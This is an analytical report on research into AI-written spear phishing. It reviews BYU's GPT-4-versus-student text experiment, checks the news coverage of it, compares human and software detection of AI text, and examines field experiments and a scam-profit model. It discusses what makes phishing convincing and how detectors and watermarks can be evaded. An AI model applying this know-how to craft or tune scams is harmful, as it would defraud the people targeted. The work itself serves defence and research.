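The phrase "matched or outperformed" is even less informative when applied to individual messages. If one GPT-4 message and one student message were picked at random from the 300, the GPT-4 message would do at least as well about 85% of the time, but the student message would also do at least as well about 78% of the time. Both figures are high because the targets rejected three-quarters of all the messages, so most pairs end in a tie.

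The Daily Herald wrote that AI "not only performed as well as humans but often exceeded them in deceptiveness." GPT-4 did better than the students for 12 of the 25 targets, so "often exceeded" is literally true, though the students did better for seven others. The claim that AI performed at least as well as humans is stronger than what the team concluded.

One of KSL's key takeaways was that AI-generated scams "are becoming more successful than human-written ones." KSL discloses that it produced these takeaways with the help of large language models and that its editors reviewed them. "Becoming" describes a trend, but the BYU team tested one model at one point in 2023. KSL's headline, that AI "is making" spear phishing more successful, is a claim about real-world scams, and the experiment included none. Other evidence may support both statements, but they aren't findings of this study.

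KSL, citing the university, reported that people were 2.3 times more likely to click when a message mentioned a coworker than when it came from a generic organization. This figure does not appear in the main text of the journal paper. The supplement's table of contents lists computer classification of the messages, a search for groups of similar messages, and planning for sample size, but no analysis of coworkers.

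The 2.3 figure probably didn't come from this experiment. The survey asked targets about their job and workplace but not their coworkers, so GPT-4 and the students had to invent any colleague they mentioned. The figure more likely came from the team's follow-up study, *Engineered Persuasion*, which tested emails that named a real coworker. KSL doesn't mention a second study, so a reader would assume that the 2.3 and the 28% came from the same experiment. Without a traceable source, readers also can't tell whether 2.3 is a ratio of click rates or an odds ratio.

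## What made a message convincing

In the BYU study, a message's topic mattered more than whether GPT-4 or a student wrote it. Targets said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. The advantage of job messages over the other topics was about three times GPT-4's advantage over the students, and it is the study's best-supported result.

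### Messages about work

Each target judged four messages on each topic, so the three percentages are also counts out of 100. Francia and colleagues compared the topics in pairs. Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for an intended click | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted p-value (clicks) | Adjusted p-value (rankings) |
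|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job against hobby | 2.61 | 1.16 to 5.89 | 0.041 | 0.493 |
| Job against social media | 2.99 | 1.50 to 5.97 | 0.006 | 0.147 |
| Hobby against social media | 1.15 | 0.51 to 2.57 | 0.743 | 0.493 |

The direction of the job effect is fairly certain, but its size is unclear. If the true rate for hobby messages were 19%, the rate for job messages could be anywhere from about 21% to 58%, based on the first interval.

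The topics ranked in the same order, with average places of 5.71 for jobs, 6.66 for hobbies and 7.13 for social media, but none of the differences is statistically reliable. One possible reason is that job messages split opinion. If people ranked messages that fit their work near the top and messages that got it wrong near the bottom, the average place would stay near the middle even as the number of intended clicks rose. The interviews are consistent with this explanation, but the team didn't test it.

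It's also unclear why work messages did better. A work message may feel like an obligation, whereas people can ignore an invitation about a hobby without consequence. One target said of such an invitation that "this interests me and it could exist," but still would not have clicked. But the authors also had more information to use when writing about work. They knew the target's occupation and workplace, while the social media topic was based on a single possession the target had posted about. Many targets also had ties to the university, whose official messages the student authors knew well.

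Work messages also vary widely in how well they work. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an experiment at UC San Diego Health in which 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. BYU's 38% is an average over the job messages GPT-4 and the students happened to write, so another set could have done much better or worse.

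### The reasons people gave

The researchers grouped the targets' explanations of their rankings into eight themes.

| Theme | Targets who mentioned it | As convincing | As suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance | 19 (76%) | 17 | 17 |
| Sender | 17 (68%) | 7 | 17 |
| Web address | 16 (64%) | 6 | 10 for shortened links, 6 for misspellings |
| Medium (a text, as opposed to an email or call) | 10 (40%) | Few | Most |
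| Style | 10 (40%) | 4 | 6 for emojis, 2 for tone |
| Urgency | 8 (32%) | 2 | 6 |
| Inaccuracies | 7 (28%) | 0 | 7 |
| Rewards | 7 (28%) | 7 | 6 |

These counts are approximate. Only one primary coder went through each transcript, and the team discussed the themes together but did not measure agreement between coders. Each target accounts for four percentage points, so a few different coding decisions could reorder the lower half of the table. The interviewers also asked open questions instead of going through a checklist, so the 15 people who never mentioned style may not have thought of it.

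Personal relevance ranked first partly because every message in the study was personalized. Of the 19 people who brought up relevance, at least 15 cited it in favor of some messages and against others. A banker at a credit union thought a fake fraud alert looked just like the ones at work. Another person distrusted a dance offer because they no longer danced, and a third had no account on the social network that a message mentioned.

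### One feature, opposite reactions

Two targets said urgent wording made them more likely to click. Both described a problem they would want to fix at once, such as suspicious activity on a university account. Six others took urgency as a sign of a scam, and one described it as a way to make people "shut off your logical brain."

People were just as divided over urgency in the team's follow-up study of workplace emails. Francia and colleagues counted 43 comments that treated urgency as a point in an email's favor and 39 that treated it as a point against. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), the early GPT-4 email experiment, also found that people's reasons for clicking or not clicking often contradicted one another.

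People disagreed more about what a safe web address looks like than about whether the address mattered. Ten BYU targets were wary of shortened links, which hide the destination, and six noticed misspelled names. Others were reassured by an address ending in .edu, by "https," or by their own name in the link. The last two are poor evidence of safety, because a fraudulent site can also use https, which only encrypts the connection, and anyone can put a person's name in a link.

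An .edu ending is better evidence, because only recognized American colleges can register one. But on a printed sheet, an author can write any address. A real scammer who wanted a working .edu link would have to break into a university's website or settle for a lookalike address, and so may not earn all the trust that targets placed in these links.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

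The BYU data suggest that people don't always know why they trust a message. Six targets said that emojis made a message less credible, and none said the opposite. Yet about two-thirds of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, against 2% of the students', and GPT-4's messages still did nominally better. The emojis may still have reduced the number of clicks GPT-4's messages received.

Length may also have mattered, since each additional 100 characters was associated with 30% higher odds of an intended click. Length is not among the eight themes, but longer texts may have done better because they had room for more specific details, which the targets did talk about.

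*Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) analyzed nine simulated phishing emails that a British public body had sent to about 62,000 employees. Emails that invoked authority drew more clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that urgency also increased clicking, though by less, and that employees in focus groups said they relied on other things, such as whether the sender was authentic. The focus groups came from a different organization, so this doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own behavior. Still, the six BYU targets who said urgency put them off might resist it less on a busy day than they think.

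A newer experiment, *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Its preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. Individual cues may still matter, because strong and weak cues within a type could cancel out in this comparison.

For text messages, the closest comparison is *Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection* (Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman, 2025), an online survey of 187 smartphone users. Participants saw screenshots of nine real texts and seven fake ones, and were asked to click on the parts that affected how comfortable they felt about responding. Their odds of correctly identifying a fake were almost twice as high when they clicked on the sender's number or address, and 1.5 times as high when they clicked on the web address. This doesn't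 prove that looking at the sender helps, since people who are already suspicious may look there first, but it suggests that BYU's printed sheets, which had no sender's number, left out one of the most useful cues. When BYU's targets talked about the sender, they meant the person or organization named in the text.

Because BYU used no genuine messages, its interviews can show what makes people suspicious, but not whether their suspicion helps them tell a scam from a real message. In the survey, participants recognized 67.1% of the fake texts but only 43.6% of the real ones, and those who focused on the sender became less willing to respond to real texts as well. Someone who distrusts every shortened link will reject many scams along with some real delivery notices.

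### How personalization fails

Most of the inaccuracies that targets noticed were about their own lives. One said "there's no Mike at work," and another received a text that mentioned a Sarah on the team but knew of no one by that name. An employee who had nothing to do with payments received a question about them. A librarian was suspicious of a message about a decision that would normally have gone through the librarian. One text offered a deal on a hiking trail that the target knew was free.

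GPT-4 and the students started from accurate facts, so many of their mistakes were in the details they added. To sound like an insider, an author has to guess at colleagues and duties, and the target can usually tell from memory whether the guess is right.

For illustration, suppose that 20% of people would click on a text that names no colleague, 30% on one that names a real colleague, and 5% on one that names an invented colleague. Including a name then gets more clicks only if the name is right more than 60% of the time. Without a source of real names, the vaguer message would probably work better. But vagueness has a drawback too, since some targets complained that a message contained too little about them specifically.

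A message can also fail because of the channel it arrives through. One target's employer had warned staff that all valid messages would come by email. Another target said their employer would never text about security, and a third said their colleagues used Slack or WhatsApp. Job messages still did best in the study, even though some targets found it odd to get a text from work at all.

Switching to email in the follow-up didn't solve the problem, as 58 of the 62 comments about the channel were negative. Participants said they would have expected a phone call, or would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of following a link. These habits vary by workplace and seldom appear in public profiles, so they are hard for an outsider to imitate.

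A message can be more convincing when it matches something the recipient already expects. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, describes a person who fell for a gift card scam while waiting for a real reward. It also reports that people overlook signs of fraud when they believe they have an account with the company named in the text. However, Timko and colleagues found that familiarity with a brand did not predict how well people told real texts from fake ones. People are probably less suspicious of a message they expect than of one that only names a familiar company.

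### Accurate information and fluent writing

All this suggests that what a scammer knows about the target may matter more than how well the message is written. The BYU team's best test of this is the follow-up study, because one model wrote all the emails while the amount of information about the target varied. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases at the lowest of the four levels of information and 43.0% at the highest. The two middle levels, both at about 36%, were not reliably different from the lowest.

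In their written explanations, participants made 220 favorable comments about personal details and 109 unfavorable ones. Comments about style were almost evenly divided, with 152 favorable and 174 unfavorable. The unfavorable comments about details often concerned errors like those in the text messages, such as a reference to lesson plans that the person never wrote. More information did not always make a message more convincing. One participant gave 100 out of 100 to an email based only on the employer's name.

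The odds ratio between the highest and lowest levels is 2.29, with an interval from 1.52 to 3.43. This is probably the source of KSL's figure of 2.3 for messages that mention a coworker. If so, KSL reported an odds ratio as though it were a ratio of probabilities. People were about 1.35 times as likely to say they would click at the highest level (43.0%) as at the lowest (31.9%). The highest level also added much more than the mention of a coworker, so the increase can't be credited to that alone.

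Neither BYU study included deliberately clumsy messages, so the interviews may understate how much fluency matters. Good writing may matter a great deal up to a certain standard and very little beyond it, and the students and GPT-4 may both have reached that standard. If so, an LLM could make a large difference for a scammer with poor English, which these studies were not designed to detect.

A field experiment by Czybik and colleagues also suggests that information about the recipient makes an already well-written message more convincing. Personalized emails drew more clicks than generic ones, whether a person or an LLM had written the generic version.

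## Whether people or software could tell AI messages from human ones

After ranking their messages and explaining their rankings, the targets marked the ones they thought an AI had written. Researchers call this kind of judgment source attribution. The targets correctly identified the source of 156 of the 300 messages, or 52.0%.

| | Labeled as AI | Labeled as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 messages | 78 | 72 | 150 |
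| Student messages | 72 | 78 | 150 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Someone who tossed a coin for each message would get about 150 right, and would get 156 or more about a quarter of the time. Francia and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 44.6% to 59.3% for the targets' accuracy. The interval includes 50%, so the result can't be told apart from guessing.

The targets may have had some ability to tell the messages apart, but the interval suggests it was slight. Even at the upper end, 59.3%, they would have mislabeled about two in every five messages. The interval for intended clicks, by contrast, included differences large enough to matter to a scammer.

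The interval is also about 30% wider than it would be for 300 independent guesses, so some targets may have guessed mostly right and others mostly wrong. This could happen if people applied their own rules consistently and some of those rules were backwards.

### The cues the targets used

Twelve of the 25 targets said they were unsure, and one called the choice "just a feeling." The other explanations cited many features of the texts. For some of these features, the researchers' description of the messages shows whether they were good cues.

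| Cue | What targets inferred | What the messages were like |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Two took them as a sign of AI, three as a sign of a person | In 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students' |
| Length | Four expected AI messages to be longer | 338 characters on average for GPT-4, 238 for students |
| Web address | Two took an odd or shortened link as a sign of AI | The researchers' shortened links were mostly in student messages |
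| Personal detail | Five took a lack of it as a sign of AI, four took its presence as a sign of a person | Both sources wrote from the same facts |

Targets also mentioned formality, but one thought AI messages were either "overly informal or overly formal," which is too broad to be much help in identifying them. Several thought that perfect grammar pointed to AI and that typos and slang pointed to a person. One took pressure to act immediately as a sign of a human author, believing that an AI couldn't apply it.

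Someone who labeled every message with an emoji as AI-written and every other message as human-written would have been right about 82% of the time.

Only five targets mentioned emojis, and three of those wrongly took them as a sign of a human writer because they weren't sure an AI could produce them. One of the three had never asked an AI to use emojis. The targets also couldn't check their rules as they went, because they could learn the answers only after labeling all 12 messages. The researchers who calculated the 66% and 2% figures already knew who had written each message.

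Most people outside the study are in much the same position. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* argues that hardly anyone has rigorously tested their ability to spot AI writing, so they can overestimate it without being corrected. Someone who mistakes AI text for human writing will usually never find out.

### How well people do with newer models

The BYU figure is typical of recent studies. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were statistically above 50%. Ramos based each confidence interval on the number of people judging, which was often below 30, so some of these studies were too small to detect a modest ability to tell the difference. Still, most of the estimates were close to 50%.

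In one of the reviewed studies, 21 security professionals correctly classified phishing-related content in several media 57% of the time. That is slightly better than BYU's volunteers did, but still too low to rely on when deciding which messages to trust. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that listeners to scam calls told AI voices from human ones only 37.5% of the time, and that a subgroup with earlier phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips.

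People seem to have trouble recognizing AI writing whichever model produced it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably recognize the output of any of six LLMs, including small ones that anyone can download. These readers had more text to judge than BYU's targets did, since news articles are much longer than text messages.

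Practice may help more than instruction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, summarizes earlier experiments in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But it cites evidence that people who use LLMs for writing every day identify AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy and can point to specific features that give it away. If BYU repeated the labeling task today with the same messages, people who had since read a lot of chatbot output might well notice the emojis. It is less clear whether they would do as well with messages from a newer model, because it may write differently and a scammer can ask it to leave out emojis.

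All these experiments, like BYU's, prompted people to look for AI. Zhu and Molnar also tested people without that prompt, in an experiment described in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. Participants who knew that an AI had written a personal message, such as an apology, judged the sender harshly. Those who were told nothing about authorship judged the sender as favorably as those who believed a person had written it, so the possibility of AI apparently didn't affect their impressions.

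### What the software picked up

The BYU team also gave the 300 messages to a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into categories. The test had four steps:

1. An OpenAI model converted each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar messages get similar lists.
2. The researchers divided the 25 targets into five groups of five. They set one group aside and trained a logistic regression on the 240 messages for the other 20 targets, telling it which source had written each.
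3. The trained classifier predicted the source of the 60 messages for the five targets it had not seen.
4. The researchers repeated this with each group in turn, so that every message received one prediction.

Keeping each target's messages in the same set matters because they refer to the same job, hobby and possession. If the messages to a librarian had been split between the training and test sets, the classifier could have scored better by recognizing the librarian's details.

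The researchers then tried to remove the obvious giveaways. They made all links the same, deleted emojis and punctuation, replaced digits with a common marker and put everything in lower case. In the strictest version, they also paired each GPT-4 message with a student message on the same topic for the same target, and cut the longer one to the length of the shorter.

The classifier still identified 90.0% of GPT-4's messages and 87.3% of the students', for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 88.7%. It correctly identified the source of 266 out of 300 messages, compared with 156 for the targets.

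So the two sets of texts differed in more than emojis and links. It's hard to say how, because the numbers in an embedding don't correspond to features a person could name. Cutting the messages may also have introduced a difference, since GPT-4's messages tended to be longer and so probably lost their endings more often. Without the cutting, balanced accuracy was 91.0%, but the classifier could then use length.

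The comparison with people is also uneven, because the classifier was trained on 240 labeled examples before each test and the targets had none. The result shows that the texts contained usable information about their source, but not that software is inherently better than people at detecting it.

### Why this is not a general AI detector

The classifier learned to distinguish one model's answers to one simple instruction from messages written by one group of students. It may have partly learned to recognize the students' hurried writing, so it might mistake messages that a scammer wrote slowly and carefully for GPT-4's.

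A scammer can also change the text, and could do so by editing it by hand or asking the model for a different style. Francia and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others in which software reworded AI-written passages, using a detector's scores as a guide, and made several detectors much less effective.

Using much more data, Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026) found in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* that a change of model can be enough to cause problems for classifiers. They collected 5,000 phishing emails written by people and 4,986 written by three newer models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3. Their classifiers used 17 measures of style, such as word length, politeness and how often the text mentions a deadline.

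The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, a measure that combines the share of AI emails caught with the share of flagged emails that really are AI-written. A perfect score is 1. When the training and test emails came from the same model, the better classifier scored between 0.95 and 0.97. When they came from different models, the average fell to about 0.72. Emails from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were similar enough that a classifier trained on one model's emails worked on the other's, but one trained on DeepSeek's emails scored only 0.47 on Llama's.

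Even with an unfamiliar model, the classifiers still gave a randomly chosen AI email a higher score than a randomly chosen human one more than 96% of the time. The problem was the cutoff above which the software calls an email AI-written. When the researchers reset it using a sample of the new model's emails, the average F1 recovered to 0.957. Training on emails from all three models together worked even better, with a score of 0.997 on each.

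Resetting the cutoff is harder in practice than it looks from these figures. Gutierrez and colleagues expect security analysts to supply the labeled sample as part of their normal work. But analysts normally label emails as phishing or legitimate, and this method requires labels for whether an AI or a person wrote them, which people are bad at judging. Analysts could instead generate their own examples if they knew which model the scammers had switched to.

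The age of the human emails is also a problem. Most came from collections assembled in 2008 or earlier, and phishing has changed since then. Some of the apparent difference between AI and human writing may reflect when the emails were written, so the high scores could overstate how well AI messages can be told apart from human scams written today.

Most of the human-written emails that the software classified as AI-written were polished imitations of corporate notices. The AI-written emails it classified as human were mostly dry and bureaucratic, with no obvious pressure to act. In both cases, the software was responding to a style that both people and models can use.

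Watermarking is a possible alternative to judging style. A model's developer makes it leave a hidden statistical pattern in its word choices, which software can later look for. Wall (2025), in *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails*, explores watermarking as a complement to trained classifiers. Scammers can avoid it by using a downloadable model without a watermark or by rewording the text until the pattern is gone.

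### Detecting AI is different from detecting a scam

All 300 BYU messages were phishing, including the ones students wrote, so correctly telling AI messages from human ones would not have shown a target which were safe. It could even have done harm if someone noticed a typo or slang, concluded that a real person was writing, and became less careful.

A filter that blocked AI writing would also block legitimate messages, including useful advice, because many people and companies now write with AI. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of a weight-loss program, participants rated 82% of the AI-written messages in the second phase as at least somewhat helpful, compared with 88% of the human-written ones. They mistook half of the AI messages for human ones.

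Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages are scams, and that AI wrote 80 of the scams and 270 of the 900 legitimate messages. A detector that identified AI-written messages perfectly would flag 350 messages, of which only 23% would be scams, and it would miss the 20 scams that people wrote. As legitimate use of AI grows, the share of flagged messages that are scams falls further.

News coverage often conflates whether people can tell that an email is legitimate with whether they can tell that a person wrote it. eSecurity Planet's *Most People Can’t Tell AI Phishing Emails from the Real Thing* reports a survey by Yubico, a company that sells security keys, in which only 30% of respondents correctly identified a legitimate email written by a person. A respondent could be right about whether the email was legitimate but wrong about whether a person wrote it, or the reverse.

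How suspicious people find an email matters more than who they think wrote it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people who didn't know the study was about AI rated how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. Personalized phishing emails from five LLMs averaged 2.75, lower than both the harmless emails (3.11) and real phishing emails from an industry database (4.44).

The gap is large, but the comparison favors the AI emails. The real phishing emails came from a database of attacks that somebody had already recognized. The harmless ones came from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and an old business email addressed to a stranger can easily look odd. The participants also weren't the phishing emails' targets, so they couldn't spot wrong details about their own lives, as BYU's targets often did.

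Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten programs that detect phishing, and nine did worse on a collection of AI-written emails than on human-written ones. The program that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two collections differed in other ways, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop.

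When one part of the experiment kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing, every detector's catch rate changed. The detector that was best on human phishing caught only 7.4% of the emails from a DeepSeek model. Another caught 87.8% of them but had about the same low overall score, roughly 0.20, which implies that it also flagged many harmless messages.

Chen and colleagues found one likely reason for the general decline. Human-written phishing emails use noticeably more persuasive language, such as appeals to authority, than ordinary human-written emails do. This difference almost disappears in AI-written emails because LLMs put such language into harmless messages too. A detector that relies on persuasive wording will therefore work less well as more ordinary business email is written by AI, even if scammers don't change their messages.

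Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote an email can still help a security team that has already identified it as phishing. Gutierrez and colleagues designed their software for this use, where a mistake doesn't block a legitimate sender. The software could help group related attacks or estimate how much phishing comes from AI. The intent behind a message matters more than its authorship when deciding whether to trust it, and Heiding and colleagues tested whether LLMs could detect that intent. Recipients also have little reason to guess at authorship, and Francia and colleagues advise them to check the sender, channel, link and request.

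## Experiments that recorded what people actually did

Several research teams have delivered AI-written messages and recorded how the recipients responded. Unlike BYU's study, their experiments can measure how much personalization adds and what a click costs the sender. They also show whether AI still does as well as human writers when those writers are professionals instead of students in a hurry.

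### What personalization adds

The largest test of personalized AI phishing took place at a German university, TU Braunschweig. Czybik and colleagues started with the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information online about 4,010 of them. For most of these people, LLMs condensed the search results into a short profile and wrote an email based on it. For 100 randomly chosen others, a researcher with expertise in phishing did this by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each person.

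The remaining employees received a generic email, either a template from the university's earlier phishing training or one written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Observed click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by the expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalized by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

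Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the LLMs' personalized emails, which is clicks divided by emails sent. The rate in the table is clicks divided by emails delivered, which is how they calculated the other three rows.

The researchers conclude that personalization multiplied the click rate by 2.74. They appear to have divided the 10.8% rate for all personalized emails, including the expert's, by the 3.9% rate for all generic ones. For the LLMs' emails alone, the factor is 2.6.

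Even 2.6 is probably too high, because the personalized and generic emails went to different people. Employees with no public information received only generic emails, and they clicked on them less often than their colleagues did, perhaps because people whose addresses appear on the web use those addresses more. The researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, so comparing only people with public information removes this problem.

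| Public information about the recipient | Personalized by LLMs | Generic (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.6% |
| Least | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Everyone with some information | 10.4% | 5.9% |

In this fairer comparison, personalization clearly increased the click rate, but by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5) rather than 3.

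Nearly all of the gain came from people with a small or medium amount of public information. For those with the most, the personalized emails worked barely better than the generic ones. This is surprising, since more information should allow a more convincing email. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the search results and the finished emails, and found that the LLMs paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when they had more material. People with a large public presence may also be warier, but they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, though this comparison is based on only 10 clicks among 183 people.

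Some of the gain may come from the emails' topics rather than the personal facts in them. The personalized emails were about academic business such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were a password notice and a staff survey. BYU's results for job messages suggest that topic alone can matter a great deal.

The university had also told all employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The researchers arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, but the filter would have made little difference, since it flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails when run on them.

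### Why "54% against 12%" does not compare AI with skilled humans

Heiding and colleagues found a larger difference, with fully automated AI emails drawing clicks from 54% of recipients and a control email from 12%. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Email | Clicked | Observed click rate |
|---|---|---|
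| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The researchers adapted the control email from spam in their own inboxes, toning it down until email programs accepted it. It mentioned a research seminar but was otherwise not tailored to anyone. The AI emails drew on a detailed profile of each recipient, and the instructions for writing them included advice from research on persuasion.

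The 54% figure is for carefully designed phishing, and the 12% figure is for junk mail. The human experts' email beat the junk mail by the same margin, so the gap can't be evidence that AI has a skill people lack.

AI and human experts both scored 54%, but the comparison is much less precise than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 points in favor of the experts to about 27 points in favor of AI, so the comparison could easily have missed an important advantage for either side.

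The experts also wrote only one email. The team explains in the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that they chose a research offer broad enough to suit everyone in the group. The AI tool could use each person's projects, interests and collaborators, while the experts' email used little more than a name and a connection to a university. The experiment doesn't show how well an expert would have done with the same information.

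A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which makes the result even harder to interpret. Of the 11 people who received those emails, 8 (72%) clicked, which leaves 5 clicks among the other 13 recipients (38%). If the error made the email more convincing, the version the experts intended to send may have been less effective than the AI emails. But with so few people, the difference between the two groups could well be due to chance.

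The overall click rate is also uncertain. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week. The researchers suggest that some of the other 41 rarely check their email, so the true rates could be higher. That is possible, but anyone who read the email, recognized it as phishing and didn't claim the reward would also be in that group. The measured rates could also be too high, because the participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and may have been more willing than usual to click.

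### AI against professional writers

A much larger experiment, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of whether AI can match a professional. It compared GPT-4 with a communications professional at a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the victim's organization, usually one that a scammer has taken over.

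The university's security staff already ran regular phishing tests. For this test, GPT-4 and the professional each wrote three emails from the same short briefs, and each of the 9,129 employees received one of the six. The staff recorded who clicked the link and who then entered information on the linked page.

| Email | Clicked: GPT-4 | Clicked: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional |
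|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor | 21.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| About an upcoming event | 10.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| All | 12.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 4.8% |

GPT-4's overall lead in click rate is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 2.5. BYU's interval was more than seven times as wide. If differences under five points are too small to matter, this experiment supports calling the two sources equally good, whereas BYU's could not. But five points is a generous margin when only 11% of people click, and even a lead of 2.5 points would mean almost a quarter more clicks.

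Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their test statistic corresponds to an ordinary two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The difference comes entirely from the email about an upcoming event. For the other two emails combined, the click rates were 13.0% for GPT-4 and 13.1% for the professional.

The interval accounts for chance differences between the recipients but not between the emails. Three emails by one person are a small sample of what professionals can write, and another professional might have written a better event email. The researchers also edited the professional's drafts slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. This helped isolate the effect of the writing but removed some choices that might have distinguished a good human writer.

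The topic of a message mattered more than who wrote it, as in the BYU study. Employees were more than four times as likely to click on an email that seemed to come from their supervisor as on a job offer, whoever had written it.

In Czybik and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, a human expert's personalized emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, more than twice the LLMs' 10.4%. The expert wrote to only 100 people, but even the low end of the interval for the expert's click rate, about 17%, is well above the LLMs' rate. The expert spent only two minutes writing each email, about half the time BYU's students spent on a text message.

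The choice of models probably explains much of the gap. The TU Braunschweig researchers used fairly small LLMs that they could run on their own hardware, because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid commercial services. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Heiding and colleagues used to write their AI emails, were considerably more capable than the small models, and the best models have improved since.

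Hoxhunt's figures also suggest that the model matters. AI messages fooled people 31% less often than human ones in 2023, 10% less often in 2024 and 24% more often by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells phishing training and so has an interest in alarming results, which makes its figures a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. But that interest doesn't explain why it would publish two years of figures in which AI messages did worse.

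Whether AI is at least comparable to human writers therefore depends on which AI and which humans are compared. The claim fits the results of Bethany and colleagues well. The results of Heiding and colleagues and of BYU are compatible with it, but neither study is precise enough to establish it. The claim is false for the small models at TU Braunschweig.

BYU's study does have one advantage over the field experiments. Its human messages came from 99 people, so one unusually good or bad writer could not have affected the result much. In the two large experiments, one person wrote all the human messages.

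### What a click costs

Heiding and colleagues used a simple economic model to estimate how profitable each type of email would be:

profit per hour = (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C*) / *t* − *w*

Here *p* is the click rate, *q* is the chance that a click leads to money, and *m* is the amount the scammer then makes. *C* is the computing and sending cost per email, and *t* is the number of hours a person spends on it. *w* is the hourly wage the scammer could have earned in an ordinary job. A negative result means that phishing pays less than that job would.

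The researchers set *m* at $136, based on an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for *q*, so they used one from online marketing, the median 2.35% of clicks that turn into sales. The table uses that value.

| | Control | Human experts | AI, fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Minutes of human time per email | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Expected revenue per email | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
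| Profit per hour at the average US wage ($34.55) | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 |
| Profit per hour at the average world wage ($2.25) | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 |

An expert email and an AI email bring in almost exactly the same revenue. The difference in profit comes from the time they take. In the model, the expert produces two emails an hour and the AI tool produces 60. Human help reduced the profit from AI emails to $7.40 an hour at US wages, because people spent several minutes per email on changes that hardly affected the click rate. They edited the text of about half the emails, and three-quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

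Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. This result depends heavily on their assumption that an expert spends 30 minutes on each email. That is close to the 34 minutes they needed to research and write a fully personalized email by hand in a trial with four targets. But the experts' 54% click rate came from a single email sent to the whole group.

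Half an hour of work spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each. Using that figure in the formula changes the experts' result at US wages from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48. The AI tool would still be more profitable, but by less than a factor of 50.

The researchers point out that one email can't suit a large and varied audience. This is a good argument for using AI when the recipients have little in common, but a weaker one when they share a university department or a profession, since the same offer might appeal to almost all of them.

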